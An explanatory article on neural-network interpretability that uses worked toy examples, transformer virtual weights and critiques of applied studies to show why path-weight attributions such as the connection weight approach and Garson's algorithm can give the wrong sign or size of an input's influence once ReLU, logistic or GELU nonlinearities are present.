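# Why path-weight attributions do not give signed influence in networks with nonlinear layers

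## What path weights and signed influence are

A path-weight attribution is a score for how strongly one input of a neural network affects one of its outputs. To compute it, an analyst multiplies the weights along each route from the input to the output and adds up the products. If every step in the network is linear, the score equals the input's effect on the output. Nearly all networks in use also contain nonlinear steps, which can make the score wrong in size and even in sign, so an input with a positive score may lower the output.

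Researchers compute path-weight attributions because a trained network's weights are the same for every input, so a description based only on the weights would hold in every context. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes this as the hope of reading a network "the way we read a computer program".

### Weights, units and layers

A neural network is a function made up of many small calculations, called *units*. The network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces other numbers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the *weight* of that connection, adds up the products, and adds one more number, its *bias*. It then usually puts the total through a simple function, the *nonlinearity*. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterward.

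Units come in *layers*, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier layers. The units between the network's inputs and outputs are *hidden units*.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is one of the most common nonlinearities. It is defined as ReLU(a) = max(0, a), so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (Balduzzi, 2016) treats a ReLU network as a linear network with a gate on every unit. The gate is 1 while the unit's total is positive, so a small change in the total passes through in full, and 0 while the total is negative, so a small change has no effect on what comes after.

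### Paths, and why the linear case is exact

A *path* is a route from an input to an output that passes through one unit in each layer it crosses. Its *path weight* is the product of the weights along it. *GLAI* (2025), a paper on faster training of ReLU networks, uses the same definition. The *path-weight score* of an input is the sum of the path weights of all paths from that input to the chosen output. A hidden unit can be scored the same way, using the paths that start from it. The score does not depend on the nonlinearities or the biases, and *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) sums the biases separately.

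Take a network with one hidden layer, one output and no nonlinearity. Write w_ji for the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_j for the weight from hidden unit j to the output. With biases b_j and c, the network is

h_j = Σ_i w_ji · x_i + b_j

y = Σ_j v_j · h_j + c

Putting the first line into the second and collecting everything that multiplies x_i gives

y = Σ_i (Σ_j v_j · w_ji) · x_i + (Σ_j v_j · b_j + c)

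The bracket in front of x_i holds one product, v_j · w_ji, for each hidden unit, and each of these products is the weight of one path. So the bracket is the path-weight score of input i. Call it S_i. Now move x_i from a value a to a value a′ and leave the other inputs alone. Their terms appear in the output both before and after, so they cancel, and so does the constant:

y(a′) − y(a) = S_i · (a′ − a)

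The right-hand side does not include the other inputs, and it depends on the starting value only through the size of the change, so one score gives the effect of any change on any sample. For example, if an input feeds two hidden units with weights 2 and −1, and these feed the output with weights 3 and 4, the path weights are 6 and −4 and the score is +2. Raising the input by 5 then raises the output by 10, whether the input started at 0 or at 1,000.

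The argument holds for any number of linear layers, because two linear layers collapse into one, which can then be combined with the next. Balduzzi states the general result that, in a linear network, the sensitivity of the output to any unit equals the sum of the weights of all paths from that unit to the output. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) likewise notes that the coefficients of a linear model are the slopes of its output, so a reader can see directly how each input affects the prediction. The survey counts this among the main reasons people consider linear models interpretable.

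### Signed influence, and four things that go by the name of influence

Someone using a path-weight score usually wants to know whether the input raises or lowers the output. *Signed influence* is the direction and amount by which an output f changes when an input moves from a stated value a to another stated value a′ while other stated quantities, v, stay fixed. It equals f(a′, v) − f(a, v). For a network's input, v is normally the other inputs. For a hidden unit, we also have to choose whether later units can respond to the change.

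Statisticians have long worked with nearly the same quantity. Gelman and Pardoe, in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*, define a "predictive comparison" as the change in the expected outcome divided by the change in the input, with the other inputs held constant. Because of the division, the sign is the same whether the input goes up or comes back down between the same two values. The predictive comparison equals the input's coefficient in a linear model without interactions, but in any other model it generally depends on the input's start and end values and on the other inputs.

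In practice "influence" can mean at least four different quantities. In a linear network with path-weight score S, all of them follow from S:

| Quantity | What it measures | Value in a linear network |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at a point | The rate of change of the output for a tiny change in the input | S |
| Change from a baseline | This input's share of the output difference between a reference input (the *baseline*) and the actual one | S · (actual value − baseline value) |
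| Average over data | The mean effect, per unit of change, across many samples | S |
| Effect of removal | The actual output, minus the output with this input at 0 and the others as they were | S · actual value |

Even here the four measure different things. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) models an investor's capital in ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The second investment's slope is nearly ten times the first's, which is what matters for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000, so ranking the investments by contribution reverses their order. Signs can differ too. When S is positive, an input below its baseline value has a negative change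 from the baseline.

In a nonlinear model, the four quantities differ, and a single coefficient no longer connects them. The function min(x, 5), an example from Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, is flat above 5, so at x = 8 its slope is zero, but its change from a baseline of 0 is 5. Gelman and Pardoe show a milder gap between slope and change in a logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability through an S-shaped curve. In their hypothetical example, raising an input from 0 to 1 adds about 0.2 to the probability, while the slope at 0 is only about 0.1.

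An effect calculated at the average input can also mislead. In another of Gelman and Pardoe's examples, switching on a yes-or-no input adds 0.24 to the predicted probability when the other input is at its mean, but only 0.03 when the effect is averaged over the data. The data lie at the two ends of the probability curve, where it is nearly flat, so the effect at the mean doesn't describe any of them.

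Removing an input looks similar to measuring change from a baseline, especially when the baseline is zero. But removal leaves the other inputs at their actual values, whereas a comparison with a baseline moves all the inputs to the baseline together. Ancona and colleagues ranked the pixels of a handwritten digit by the effect of removing each one, and separately by integrated gradients (a measure of change from a baseline). They then set pixels to zero one at a time, highest rank first. Following the removal ranking changed the network's output faster at the start, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated-gradients ranking had changed it more. They interpret this to mean that removal captures each pixel's individual effect, while integrated gradients better captures the joint effect of many pixels.

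They also proved that this kind of disagreement is unavoidable. Ideally, the scores of any group of inputs would add up to the effect of removing the whole group. The five attribution methods they studied meet that condition for groups of every size if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that case, all five give the same scores. A very shallow network that classified film reviews came close to behaving linearly. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the effect.

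None of the four quantities is the correct one in general. Gelman's later post *average predictive comparisons* (2024) attributes much of the confusion to "a mistaken intuition that there should be a single correct answer". That intuition does little harm with linear models, which may be why people so easily apply it to models where it does a lot of harm.

### A small network with the wrong sign

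A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show a path-weight score with the wrong sign:

f(x, g) = 3·ReLU(x + 2g − 2) − ReLU(x)

The hidden unit h₁ = ReLU(x + 2g − 2) takes x with weight 1 and g with weight 2, has a bias of −2, and feeds the output with weight 3. The hidden unit h₂ = ReLU(x) takes x with weight 1 and feeds the output with weight −1. There are three paths:

| Path | Path weight |
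|---|---|
| x → h₁ → f | 1 × 3 = +3 |
| x → h₂ → f | 1 × (−1) = −1 |
| g → h₁ → f | 2 × 3 = +6 |

The path-weight score of x is 3 − 1 = +2, and the score of g is +6. Without the two ReLUs, the formula would reduce to 3(x + 2g − 2) − x = 2x + 6g − 6, and both scores would be exact. Raising x from 0 to 1 would then add 2 to the output at any value of g.

With the ReLUs restored and g fixed at 0, increasing x from 0 to 1 raises the total inside h₁ from −2 to −1. The total is always negative, so h₁ stays at 0. Meanwhile, h₂ rises from 0 to 1, and the output falls from 0 to −1. The score of x is +2, but its signed influence for this change is −1.

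### The same ideas in a language model

Much current work with path weights concerns *transformers*, the type of network used in today's language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and finally computes a score for every token that might come next.

That raw score is a *logit*, which can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If every logit rises by the same amount, no probability changes, so an input can raise a token's logit without making that token more likely.

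The *residual stream* runs between the layers of a transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the numbers representing the original token and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes its input from this running sum through a linear map and adds its output back to the sum. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another. The other layers are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), ordinary hidden layers of the kind described above.

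Because layers only add to the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues could multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a much later one and treat the product as a direct connection, a *virtual weight*. This is a path-weight score for the stretch of residual stream between the two components. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) states that the virtual weight covers only that stretch and that the nonlinearities stay inside the components.

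A *feature* is a direction in the residual stream, or a unit, that an analyst treats as representing one concept, such as "text in French". Whether it does represent that concept needs evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, where computation happens, from features, which it describes as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. For some years most researchers avoided using single hidden units as features, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Recent results have weakened that objection. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP units are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for extracting features from a network's activity. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that people can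 describe MLP units concisely and predict their behavior. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each unit adds to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Path weights are calculated the same way whether the features are directions or units.

A *transcoder* is a wide replacement for an MLP layer, trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input with only a few of its units active at a time. These units are the learned features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used a version in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model replaced the model's MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, so an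 effect in the replacement may not occur in the original model. The replacement network is also still nonlinear, because each transcoder feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. A path through several features is active only if the input to every one of them passes its threshold.

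## Computing a path-weight score from the weights alone

Before transformers existed, ecologists and other scientists used path-weight scores on small networks to find out which of their measured variables mattered to a prediction. Two methods from that time are still in use. Garson's algorithm, from 1991, uses absolute values, so its scores have no sign. The connection weight approach, which Olden and Jackson introduced in 2002, keeps the sign and is the same as the path-weight score. Both are included in the R package that Beck describes in *NeuralNetTools* (2018).

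### Two methods for small networks

For a network with one hidden layer, the connection weight approach gives the path-weight score from the previous section, with w_ji as the weight from input i to hidden unit j and v_j as the weight from there to the output:

S_i = Σ_j v_j · w_ji

A network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units has 2,048 paths from each input to each output. Multiplying the layers' weight matrices together gives the sum over these paths for every input-output pair, so the paths don't need to be listed individually. If a network also connects inputs directly to the output, the software adds the direct weight to the sum. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* advises caution in this case because the original method did not cover such networks.

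In *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020) start from the linear case, where the scores are regression coefficients. They then apply the same formula to a network whose units pass their totals through an S-shaped logistic curve, where the argument that made the formula exact no longer holds.

Garson's algorithm starts from the same products and removes their signs. In the version that Mendez and colleagues give, each hidden unit divides one point of importance among the inputs, in proportion to the absolute path weights through that unit:

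G_i = Σ_j ( |v_j · w_ji| / Σ_k |v_j · w_jk| )

Dividing each G_i by the total over all inputs turns the results into percentages.

The small network from the previous section, f(x, g) = 3·ReLU(x + 2g − 2) − ReLU(x), has these weights:

| | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from x | 1 | 1 |
| Weight from g | 2 | 0 |
| Weight to the output | 3 | −1 |

The connection weight approach gives the scores we already know, +2 for x and +6 for g. Garson's algorithm splits one point per hidden unit among the inputs, in proportion to their absolute path weights through that unit. Through h₁ these weights are 3 for x and 6 for g, so x gets a third of the point and g gets two thirds. Only x feeds h₂, so x gets all of that unit's point. The totals are 4/3 for x and 2/3 for g, or 67% and 33%, which reverses the ranking of the two inputs.

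The reversal happens because v_j appears both above and below the division line and cancels. The unit h₂ would count for just as much if its output weight were −0.001. Other authors use Garson's name for formulas in which the output weight does not cancel. A 2025 chemistry paper, *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution*, multiplies each input's share of a hidden unit by that unit's output weight before adding up. As printed, the formula even keeps the output weight's sign. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, describe the method as adding the absolute path weights of each input and scaling the sums. On the small network, these formulas all disagree:

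| Formula | x | g |
|---|---|---|
| Connection weight approach | +2 | +6 |
| Garson, one point per hidden unit | 67% | 33% |
| Garson, shares times signed output weights | 0% | 100% |
| Garson, shares times absolute output weights | 50% | 50% |
| Garson, scaled absolute path weights | 40% | 60% |

So readers need to know which formula produced a "Garson importance" before they can interpret it. None of the percentages gives the direction of an input's influence, and according to CRAN, the archive that distributes Beck's package, the Garson function can't evaluate direction. Hu, Song and Peng (2026), in *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality*, trained a network on 10,885 questionnaires from Wuhan and used Garson's algorithm to assign 25.6% of the importance to healthy and comfortable surroundings and 17.7% to safety. Those percentages don't show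 whether safer surroundings made people more or less happy.

The connection weight approach is at least meant to measure signed influence. When an input has one positive path and one negative path, the two partly cancel in the sum, as they do for x. R Documentation describes this as an advantage over Garson's algorithm, which it is in a linear network, where opposing paths do cancel.

### Virtual weights in a transformer

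In a transformer, the residual stream takes the place of the hidden layer. A feature adds a vector to the stream, and a later feature gets its input by taking the dot product of the stream with its own input weights (multiplying matching entries and adding the products). The virtual weight between the two features is therefore the dot product of the first feature's vector with the later feature's input weights. For example, if one feature adds (2, −1) to a stream with two entries, and a later feature has input weights (3, 4), the virtual weight is 2·3 + (−1)·4 = +2.

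The calculation needs a few vectors from the trained model. Write emb(s) for the vector with which token s enters the stream, and unemb(t) for the vector whose dot product with the final stream gives the logit of token t. A transcoder feature i has an *encoder vector*, enc(i), which determines how strongly the feature responds to the stream, and a *decoder vector*, dec(i), which the feature adds to its layer's output in proportion to its activation. The direct links are then:

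| From | To | Virtual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Token s | Logit of token t | emb(s) · unemb(t) |
| Feature i | Logit of token t | dec(i) · unemb(t) |
| Token s | Feature k | emb(s) · enc(k) |
| Feature i | Later feature k | dec(i) · enc(k) |

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, calculated the links into features for language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A feature's "de-embedding" is their term for the list of its scores from every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the earliest MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*. These are all parts of European surnames, mostly Polish ones, so the list suggests what the feature responds to without running the model on any text.

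A feature can also affect a later feature at another token's position through an attention head. The head applies a fixed matrix, W_OV, to the information it moves, so the virtual weight becomes enc(k) · (W_OV dec(i)). The head then multiplies the result by an attention weight that depends on the text. Attention weights are never negative, so they change the size of this link but not its sign.

For two features at the same position, Dunefsky and colleagues split the contribution of feature i to feature k into two factors:

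contribution = (activation of i) × (dec(i) · enc(k))

The activation depends on the text, but the dot product is *input-invariant*, meaning it is the same for every text once training is over. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted this split because we can infer little about other inputs from a test on one. For example, an experiment on a single sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether it always does, or whether a feature for English surnames would do the same.

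This split does not work for sparse autoencoder features with an MLP layer between them. One feature's effect on the other must then pass through the MLP's nonlinear units, so its slope changes from input to input. A transcoder moves the nonlinearity inside the feature, so the direct route from the output of one transcoder feature to the input of the next has only additions and multiplications.

The virtual weight therefore has the right sign for an earlier feature's effect on a later feature's total before the ReLU, but that effect may not change the later feature's activation. Suppose feature i has an activation of 5 and a virtual weight of +2 to feature k, so it adds 10 to k's total. If k has a bias of −12 and no other input, its total is −2 and its activation stays at zero. The plain dot product also leaves out the text-dependent factor by which most transformers rescale the stream before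 each layer.

To score a longer route, an analyst multiplies the virtual weights along it. Counting the direct route and every route through one later feature, the score of feature i for the logit of token t is

dec(i) · unemb(t) + Σ_k (dec(i) · enc(k)) · (dec(k) · unemb(t))

The sum includes every later feature k, even those that are zero on the given text, so it has the same weakness as the score of x in the small network. A transcoder also has far more features than the stream has dimensions, so the features' vectors overlap, and some terms will be interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does.

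### The best evidence for the scores

The strongest evidence comes from the small networks. A 2003 paper compared eight ways of estimating which variables matter to a network, but it used real ecological data, for which nobody knew the right answer. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) instead simulated data with known numerical relationships and compared each method's ranking of the variables with the true one. The connection weight approach had an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods, and was the only one that consistently put all the variables in the right order. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, came last.

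This is a good reason to prefer the connection weight approach to Garson's algorithm for ranking variables, but a weaker reason to trust the signs of its scores. Suppose three variables have true effects of +3, +2 and +1, and a method scores them −3, +2 and +1. Ranking the scores by absolute value gives the correct order, even though the most important variable has the wrong sign.

How well the result generalizes also depends on the shape of the simulated relationships, which can be straight lines even when they are known exactly. A network with logistic units can learn straight-line relationships by keeping those units in the middle of their range, where the logistic curve is almost linear. The path-weight score is then roughly proportional to a regression coefficient, so we should expect it to rank variables well. A much harder test would use variables whose effects reverse partway through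 their range or depend on other variables, because such a variable may have no single true sign for a score to match.

In the metabolite study, Mendez and colleagues found that the connection weight approach picked out similar metabolites to the coefficients of partial least squares, a linear method, on two datasets. This agreement is reassuring if the relationships are close to linear, but otherwise both methods could be wrong in the same way.

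### Reading a direction off the score

Applied researchers often treat the sign of the score as the direction of the effect. In *Predicting age at onset of type 1 diabetes in children*, Alazwari, Abdollahian and colleagues (2022) studied 359 children from three Saudi cities. They trained a network with 13 inputs and two hidden layers to predict each child's age at onset. From its connection weight scores, they report that mode of delivery at birth had the strongest positive relationship with age at onset, and that having parents related by blood had the strongest negative one. Taken literally, the negative sign means that children of related parents develop the disease at a younger age.

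Their own regression gives less reason to think so, because its coefficient for related parents is +0.04 and not statistically significant. This coefficient doesn't measure quite the same thing as the network's score, since the regression predicts the logarithm of age and includes negative interactions between related parents and the child's height and birth weight. But the regression fitted the data better than the network did, so it's hard to see why one should prefer the network's sign.

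Alazwari and colleagues also conclude that a family history of diabetes has no substantial importance, because its score is close to zero. A score near zero can mean that all the paths are weak, or that strong paths have opposite signs and cancel in the sum. If the output weight of h₂ in the small network were −3 instead of −1, the score of x would be exactly 0. Yet with g at 0, raising x from 0 to 1 would lower the output by 3.

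For children aged 5 to 9, the network explained only 16% of the variation in age at onset in the test data. The study still uses the network's scores to identify the strongest positive and strongest negative relationships. Even if the signs of those scores correctly described the network, we would learn very little about diabetes from them.

A March 2026 paper, *Optimizing sonication-assisted hydrodistillation of Cinnamomum tamala essential oil*, still uses the scores to conclude that all its extraction settings had a "generally positive effect" on the results, which included the oil's yield. This is an odd summary for an optimization problem, because if yield peaks at an intermediate setting, raising the setting increases yield below the peak and reduces it above, and a single sign can't describe both.

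The most elaborate recent use is by Kiran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Type 2 diabetes prediction without labs*. They took 7,887 people from the UK Biobank health study who developed type 2 diabetes and 7,887 who stayed healthy, and trained separate networks for each group to predict one behavior or mood from the others. The networks had two hidden ReLU layers, with 64 and 32 units. For each pair of variables, they summed the path weights and took the median over 50 trained networks. They describe the result as each variable's "integrated contribution after accounting for its interactions with others". The formula can't account for interactions. In the small network, the effect of x depends on g, but the score of x is +2 whatever g is.

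They checked whether the sign was the same from one trained network to the next, which most applied studies don't do. They call a sign "highly stable" if at least 70% of the networks agree on it and "moderately stable" at 60% to 69%. The lower band is generous, because a fair coin tossed 50 times will land the same way at least 60% of the time in about one experiment out of five. White bread had a positive score for having seen a psychiatrist in exactly 60% of the healthy group's networks, and they interpret this as a modest association with more psychiatric consultation.

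For age and biscuit cereal in the healthy group, the reported score is +0.34. The study interprets this as older people eating more of it. But 64% of the 50 networks gave a negative score, so the median score can't have been positive.

Path-weight scores can also agree across networks and still be wrong. If we trained the small network 50 times and got the same weights each time, every run would give x a score of +2, which has the wrong sign when x rises from 0 to 1 with g at 0.

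### Why networks that compute the same function can have different scores

Another objection to path-weight scores is that they depend on the size of the network and on the random weights from which training starts. Pizarroso and colleagues recommend using the output's derivatives instead. Citing Beck, they write that if a network predicts accurately enough, its derivatives will be the same whatever its structure and training conditions. This is too strong, since two functions can have nearly the same values and very different derivatives. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its derivative by up to 10. Still, two networks that compute exactly the same function must have the same derivatives wherever that function is differentiable, even though their path-weight scores may differ.

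If we double all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU unit and halve the weight coming out, the network's output and every path weight stay the same. Renumbering the hidden units makes no difference either.

A unit that never turns on is another matter. Add one to the small network:

f(x, g) − 5·ReLU(x − 100)

If x never exceeds 100 in the data, the new unit always outputs zero and the network's predictions don't change on any sample. But the unit adds a path of weight −5, so the score of x falls from +2 to −3. Ordinary gradient-based training won't correct this, because it adjusts each weight according to how the error responds to it, and the error doesn't respond to the weights of a unit that outputs zero on every training sample. Unless some other rule shrinks them, those weights keep the values they had when the unit became inactive. This is one way the starting weights can affect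 the final scores, and a larger network can contain more such units.

Scores can differ even when two networks agree on every possible input. For any number a, ReLU(a) = a + ReLU(−a). Applying this to h₁ gives another way to write the small network:

f(x, g) = 3·(x + 2g − 2) + 3·ReLU(2 − x − 2g) − ReLU(x)

The term 3·(x + 2g − 2) consists of direct connections from the inputs to the output, plus a constant. The direct connection from x has weight +3. The path from x through the new ReLU unit has weight (−1)·3 = −3, and the path through h₂ still has weight −1. The score of x is now −1 instead of +2, and the score of g is 6 − 6 = 0 instead of +6, although the function is the same. With g at 0, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1 in both versions. Only the rewritten version has a score for x that matches this change, but the match is a coincidence, because the same rewriting gives g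 a score of 0 even though g affects the output.

A table in Kiran and colleagues lists 28 links from foods to moods, sleep or psychiatric visits whose sign differed between the healthy and the diabetic group. That makes 56 scores, one per link in each group, and for 24 of them fewer than 70% of the networks agreed on the sign. Some of this disagreement may have arisen because the 50 networks learned from different portions of the data and so computed different functions, rather than the same function with different weights. Comparing the networks' predictions as well as their scores would help to separate these two causes.

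R Documentation warns users not to compare connection weight scores between models. Kiran and colleagues' central result is such a comparison. They subtract the healthy group's scores from the diabetic group's and interpret the reversed signs as a reorganization of behavior in diabetes. Taking the median over 50 networks should reduce some of the random variation from starting weights, but it would not remove a consistent difference in how the two sets of networks arrange their units. Such a difference could reverse a score's sign even if the food had the same effect on the prediction in both groups.

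## How a nonlinear layer changes the sign and size of an effect

A ReLU unit passes on a change only while it is on, so some paths in a ReLU network may be blocked at any given input. The slope of the output depends only on the open paths, but the path-weight score counts all of them, open or blocked. The score of x in the small network can therefore have the wrong sign, and many of the other errors have the same cause.

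### The gated path formula

For any total a, ReLU(a) equals a times its gate. Take the network with one hidden layer again, with weights w_ji into hidden unit j and v_j out of it, and put a ReLU on each hidden unit. With G_j as the gate of unit j, the output is

y = Σ_j v_j · G_j · (Σ_i w_ji · x_i + b_j) + c

Collecting everything that multiplies x_i gives

y = Σ_i (Σ_j G_j · v_j · w_ji) · x_i + Σ_j G_j · v_j · b_j + c

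This looks like the linear formula, but the gates depend on the inputs. Still, unless some unit's total is exactly zero, a small enough change in x_i won't flip any gate. The gates then behave as constants, and the slope in x_i is the bracket in front of it. In a deeper network a path crosses several gates, and a change gets through only if all of them are open. Write W(p) for the weight of path p and A(p) for the product of its gates. Then

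slope in x_i = Σ_p A(p) · W(p)

where the sum covers all paths from input i to the output. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) proves this as a lemma. There is a matching formula for the output itself: Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, show that without biases the output is the sum of A(p) · W(p) over all paths, with each term multiplied by the value of the input where the path starts. To include biases, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, treat each bias as the start of its own paths. Nobody has to list the paths to use these formulas. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, writes the slope as a product of the weight matrices with a diagonal matrix of gates after each layer.

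For the small network, f(x, g) = 3·ReLU(x + 2g − 2) − ReLU(x), the paths are open under these conditions:

| Path | Path weight | Open when |
|---|---|---|
| x → h₁ → f | +3 | x + 2g > 2 |
| x → h₂ → f | −1 | x > 0 |
| g → h₁ → f | +6 | x + 2g > 2 |

If we set every gate to 1, the formula gives the path-weight score. As Lakshminarayanan and Singh point out, a linear network is one whose gates are 1 for all inputs. So the path-weight score is the slope of the linear network with the same weights.

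The network may never be in that state. Consider

f(x) = 6x − 5·ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(−x)

The two ReLU units are never on together, so the function is 6x − 5x = x whether x is positive or negative. Raising x by 1 therefore always raises the output by 1. But the path weights +6, −5 and −5 add up to a score of −4, which has the wrong sign at every input.

### Closed gates, and the biases that close them

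With g at 0, the slope of the small network in x takes three values:

| x, with g = 0 | Gate of h₁ | Gate of h₂ | Slope | Path-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Between 0 and 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| Above 2 | 1 | 1 | +2 | +2 |

The score is right only when x is above 2. Even there, it can mislead someone comparing the output with its value at x = 0, because the output is −2 at x = 2 and returns to 0 only at x = 3.

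The score of x can differ from the slope because h₁ has a bias. Without the bias, both gates would open at x = 0 and the slope would be +2 for every positive x. If the bias were −200 instead of −2, the score of x would still be +2, but with g at 0, the output would fall from 0 to −200 as x rose from 0 to 200.

In many trained networks, most gates are closed. *BitSparse* (2026) found that on average 92.7% of the MLP activations in Nemotron-H-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, were zero. In a model with 162 million parameters, about half were zero at the start of training and the share soon rose to 82%, so training moved the network further from the state that the score describes. Both models square the output of the ReLU, which doesn't affect when a unit is off. If units turned on independently, about 0.5% of the paths through two layers like Nemotron's would be open at a time.

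Some units may never turn on. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran over 20 million tokens of varied text through the OPT language models, which use ReLU units. In some layers of the largest model (66 billion parameters), more than 70% of the units stayed off throughout. All the layers with many such units were in the first half of the network. Some of these units may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the text. Either way, the path-weight score counts the paths through them in full, as it did the path through ReLU(x − 100) in the previous section.

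In a network with random weights, the score has the same sign as the slope more often than not, because the open paths are part of the sum, but the signs agree less often as layers are added. We can calculate how often they agree using the model in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, where half the units in each layer are on and the gates don't depend on the weights. With one hidden layer, half the paths are open and add up to the slope, while the other half are closed and add only noise to the score. In a wide layer the two sums are independent and have the same variance, so the score and the slope have the same sign three times out of four. With two hidden layers, a quarter of the paths are open, and the signs agree two times out of three. With ten, about one path in a thousand is open, and the signs agree 51% of the time.

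Trained networks aren't random, so their scores may do better than this. But there is some evidence that the gates, which the score leaves out, hold much of what a network learns. Lakshminarayanan and Singh froze the gates of a trained image classifier and used them in a second network that started from random weights. After training, the second network generalized as well as an ordinary ReLU network. They conclude that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is in its gates. This seems a little strong to me, since the second network also learned its weights from labeled images. But the experiment suggests that very different path weights can work equally well with the same gates.

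### Another input can open the gate

In the small network, h₁ turns on when x exceeds 2 − 2g, so the value of g decides where the slope changes. With g at 1, both gates open at x = 0, and the slope is +2 for every positive x, exactly as the score has it. With g at 2, h₁ turns on at x = −2, before h₂ does, and the slope between −2 and 0 is +3. The effect of the same change in x therefore varies with g:

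| g | Change in the output when x rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 1/2 | −1 |
| 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | +2 |

Someone who asks whether x raises the output has to say what g is.

Language models contain many units that turn on only for specific inputs. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 units in the largest OPT model that each detect a few tokens, usually variants of one word. One of them turns on for "weather" and "Weather" and raises the logits of "patterns" and "conditions" for the next token. At nearly all other tokens the unit is off, so no path through it affects the logit of "patterns".

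In a deep network, even the correct slope at one input may be little help in predicting the slope at another. In the random networks of *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, the correlation between the slopes at two different inputs halves with every layer, so after ten layers it is about 0.001. Connections that skip layers, like the residual stream of a transformer, slow the decline. In networks with these connections but no normalization, the correlation after ten layers is about 0.06.

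### Saturation

A ReLU gate has only two possible values, but the same formula works for smooth activations if the gate is the slope of the activation at the unit's current total. Pizarroso and colleagues calculate derivatives this way in their R package, NeuralSens, multiplying each weight matrix by a matrix of activation slopes.

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), was the activation in many of the small networks for which people first used path-weight scores. Its slope is greatest at a = 0, where it is 0.25, so a path through one logistic layer passes on at most a quarter of its path weight, and a path through two passes on at most a sixteenth. Far from zero the function is nearly flat, and we call the unit *saturated*. At a = 5, for example, the slope is only about 0.007.

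If all units had the same slope, the score would be wrong only in size. The sign can go wrong because some units are more saturated than others. Suppose an input has a path of weight +10 through a unit whose total is 5, and a path of weight −4 through a unit whose total is 0. The score is +6, but the slope is

10 × 0.0066 − 4 × 0.25 ≈ −0.93

The path with the larger weight contributes almost nothing because it passes through a saturated unit, whose output barely changes when the input changes slightly. A large change in the right direction could bring the unit out of saturation, so the slope at one point may not describe the effect of that change.

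### Activations that can decrease

With ReLU and the logistic function, a closed or saturated gate can remove a path from the sum but can't reverse its sign. Other popular activations can reverse it, including GELU, which many transformers use. GELU multiplies a unit's total a by Φ(a), the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. As with ReLU, the result is close to a for large positive totals and close to 0 for large negative ones. In between, GELU dips below zero, falling from nearly 0 to about −0.17 as a rises from a large negative value to about −0.75, and then it starts to climb. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), which introduced the function, suggests that this dip and the curvature may make it easier for a network to approximate complicated functions.

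The slope of GELU at input a is Φ(a) + a·φ(a), where φ is the standard normal density. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) finds the slope's extremes by differentiating again, which gives φ(a)·(2 − a²). This is zero only at a = ±√2. At √2 the slope is about 1.129. The slopes at a and −a add up to 1, so at −√2 the slope is about −0.129.

As a result, a path's weight can have the wrong sign even when there is no other path. Suppose an input feeds a GELU unit with weight 1, and the unit feeds the output with weight 4, so the only path has weight +4. If the input raises the unit's total input from −2 to −1, the unit's output falls from −0.046 to −0.159, and the network's output falls by about 0.45.

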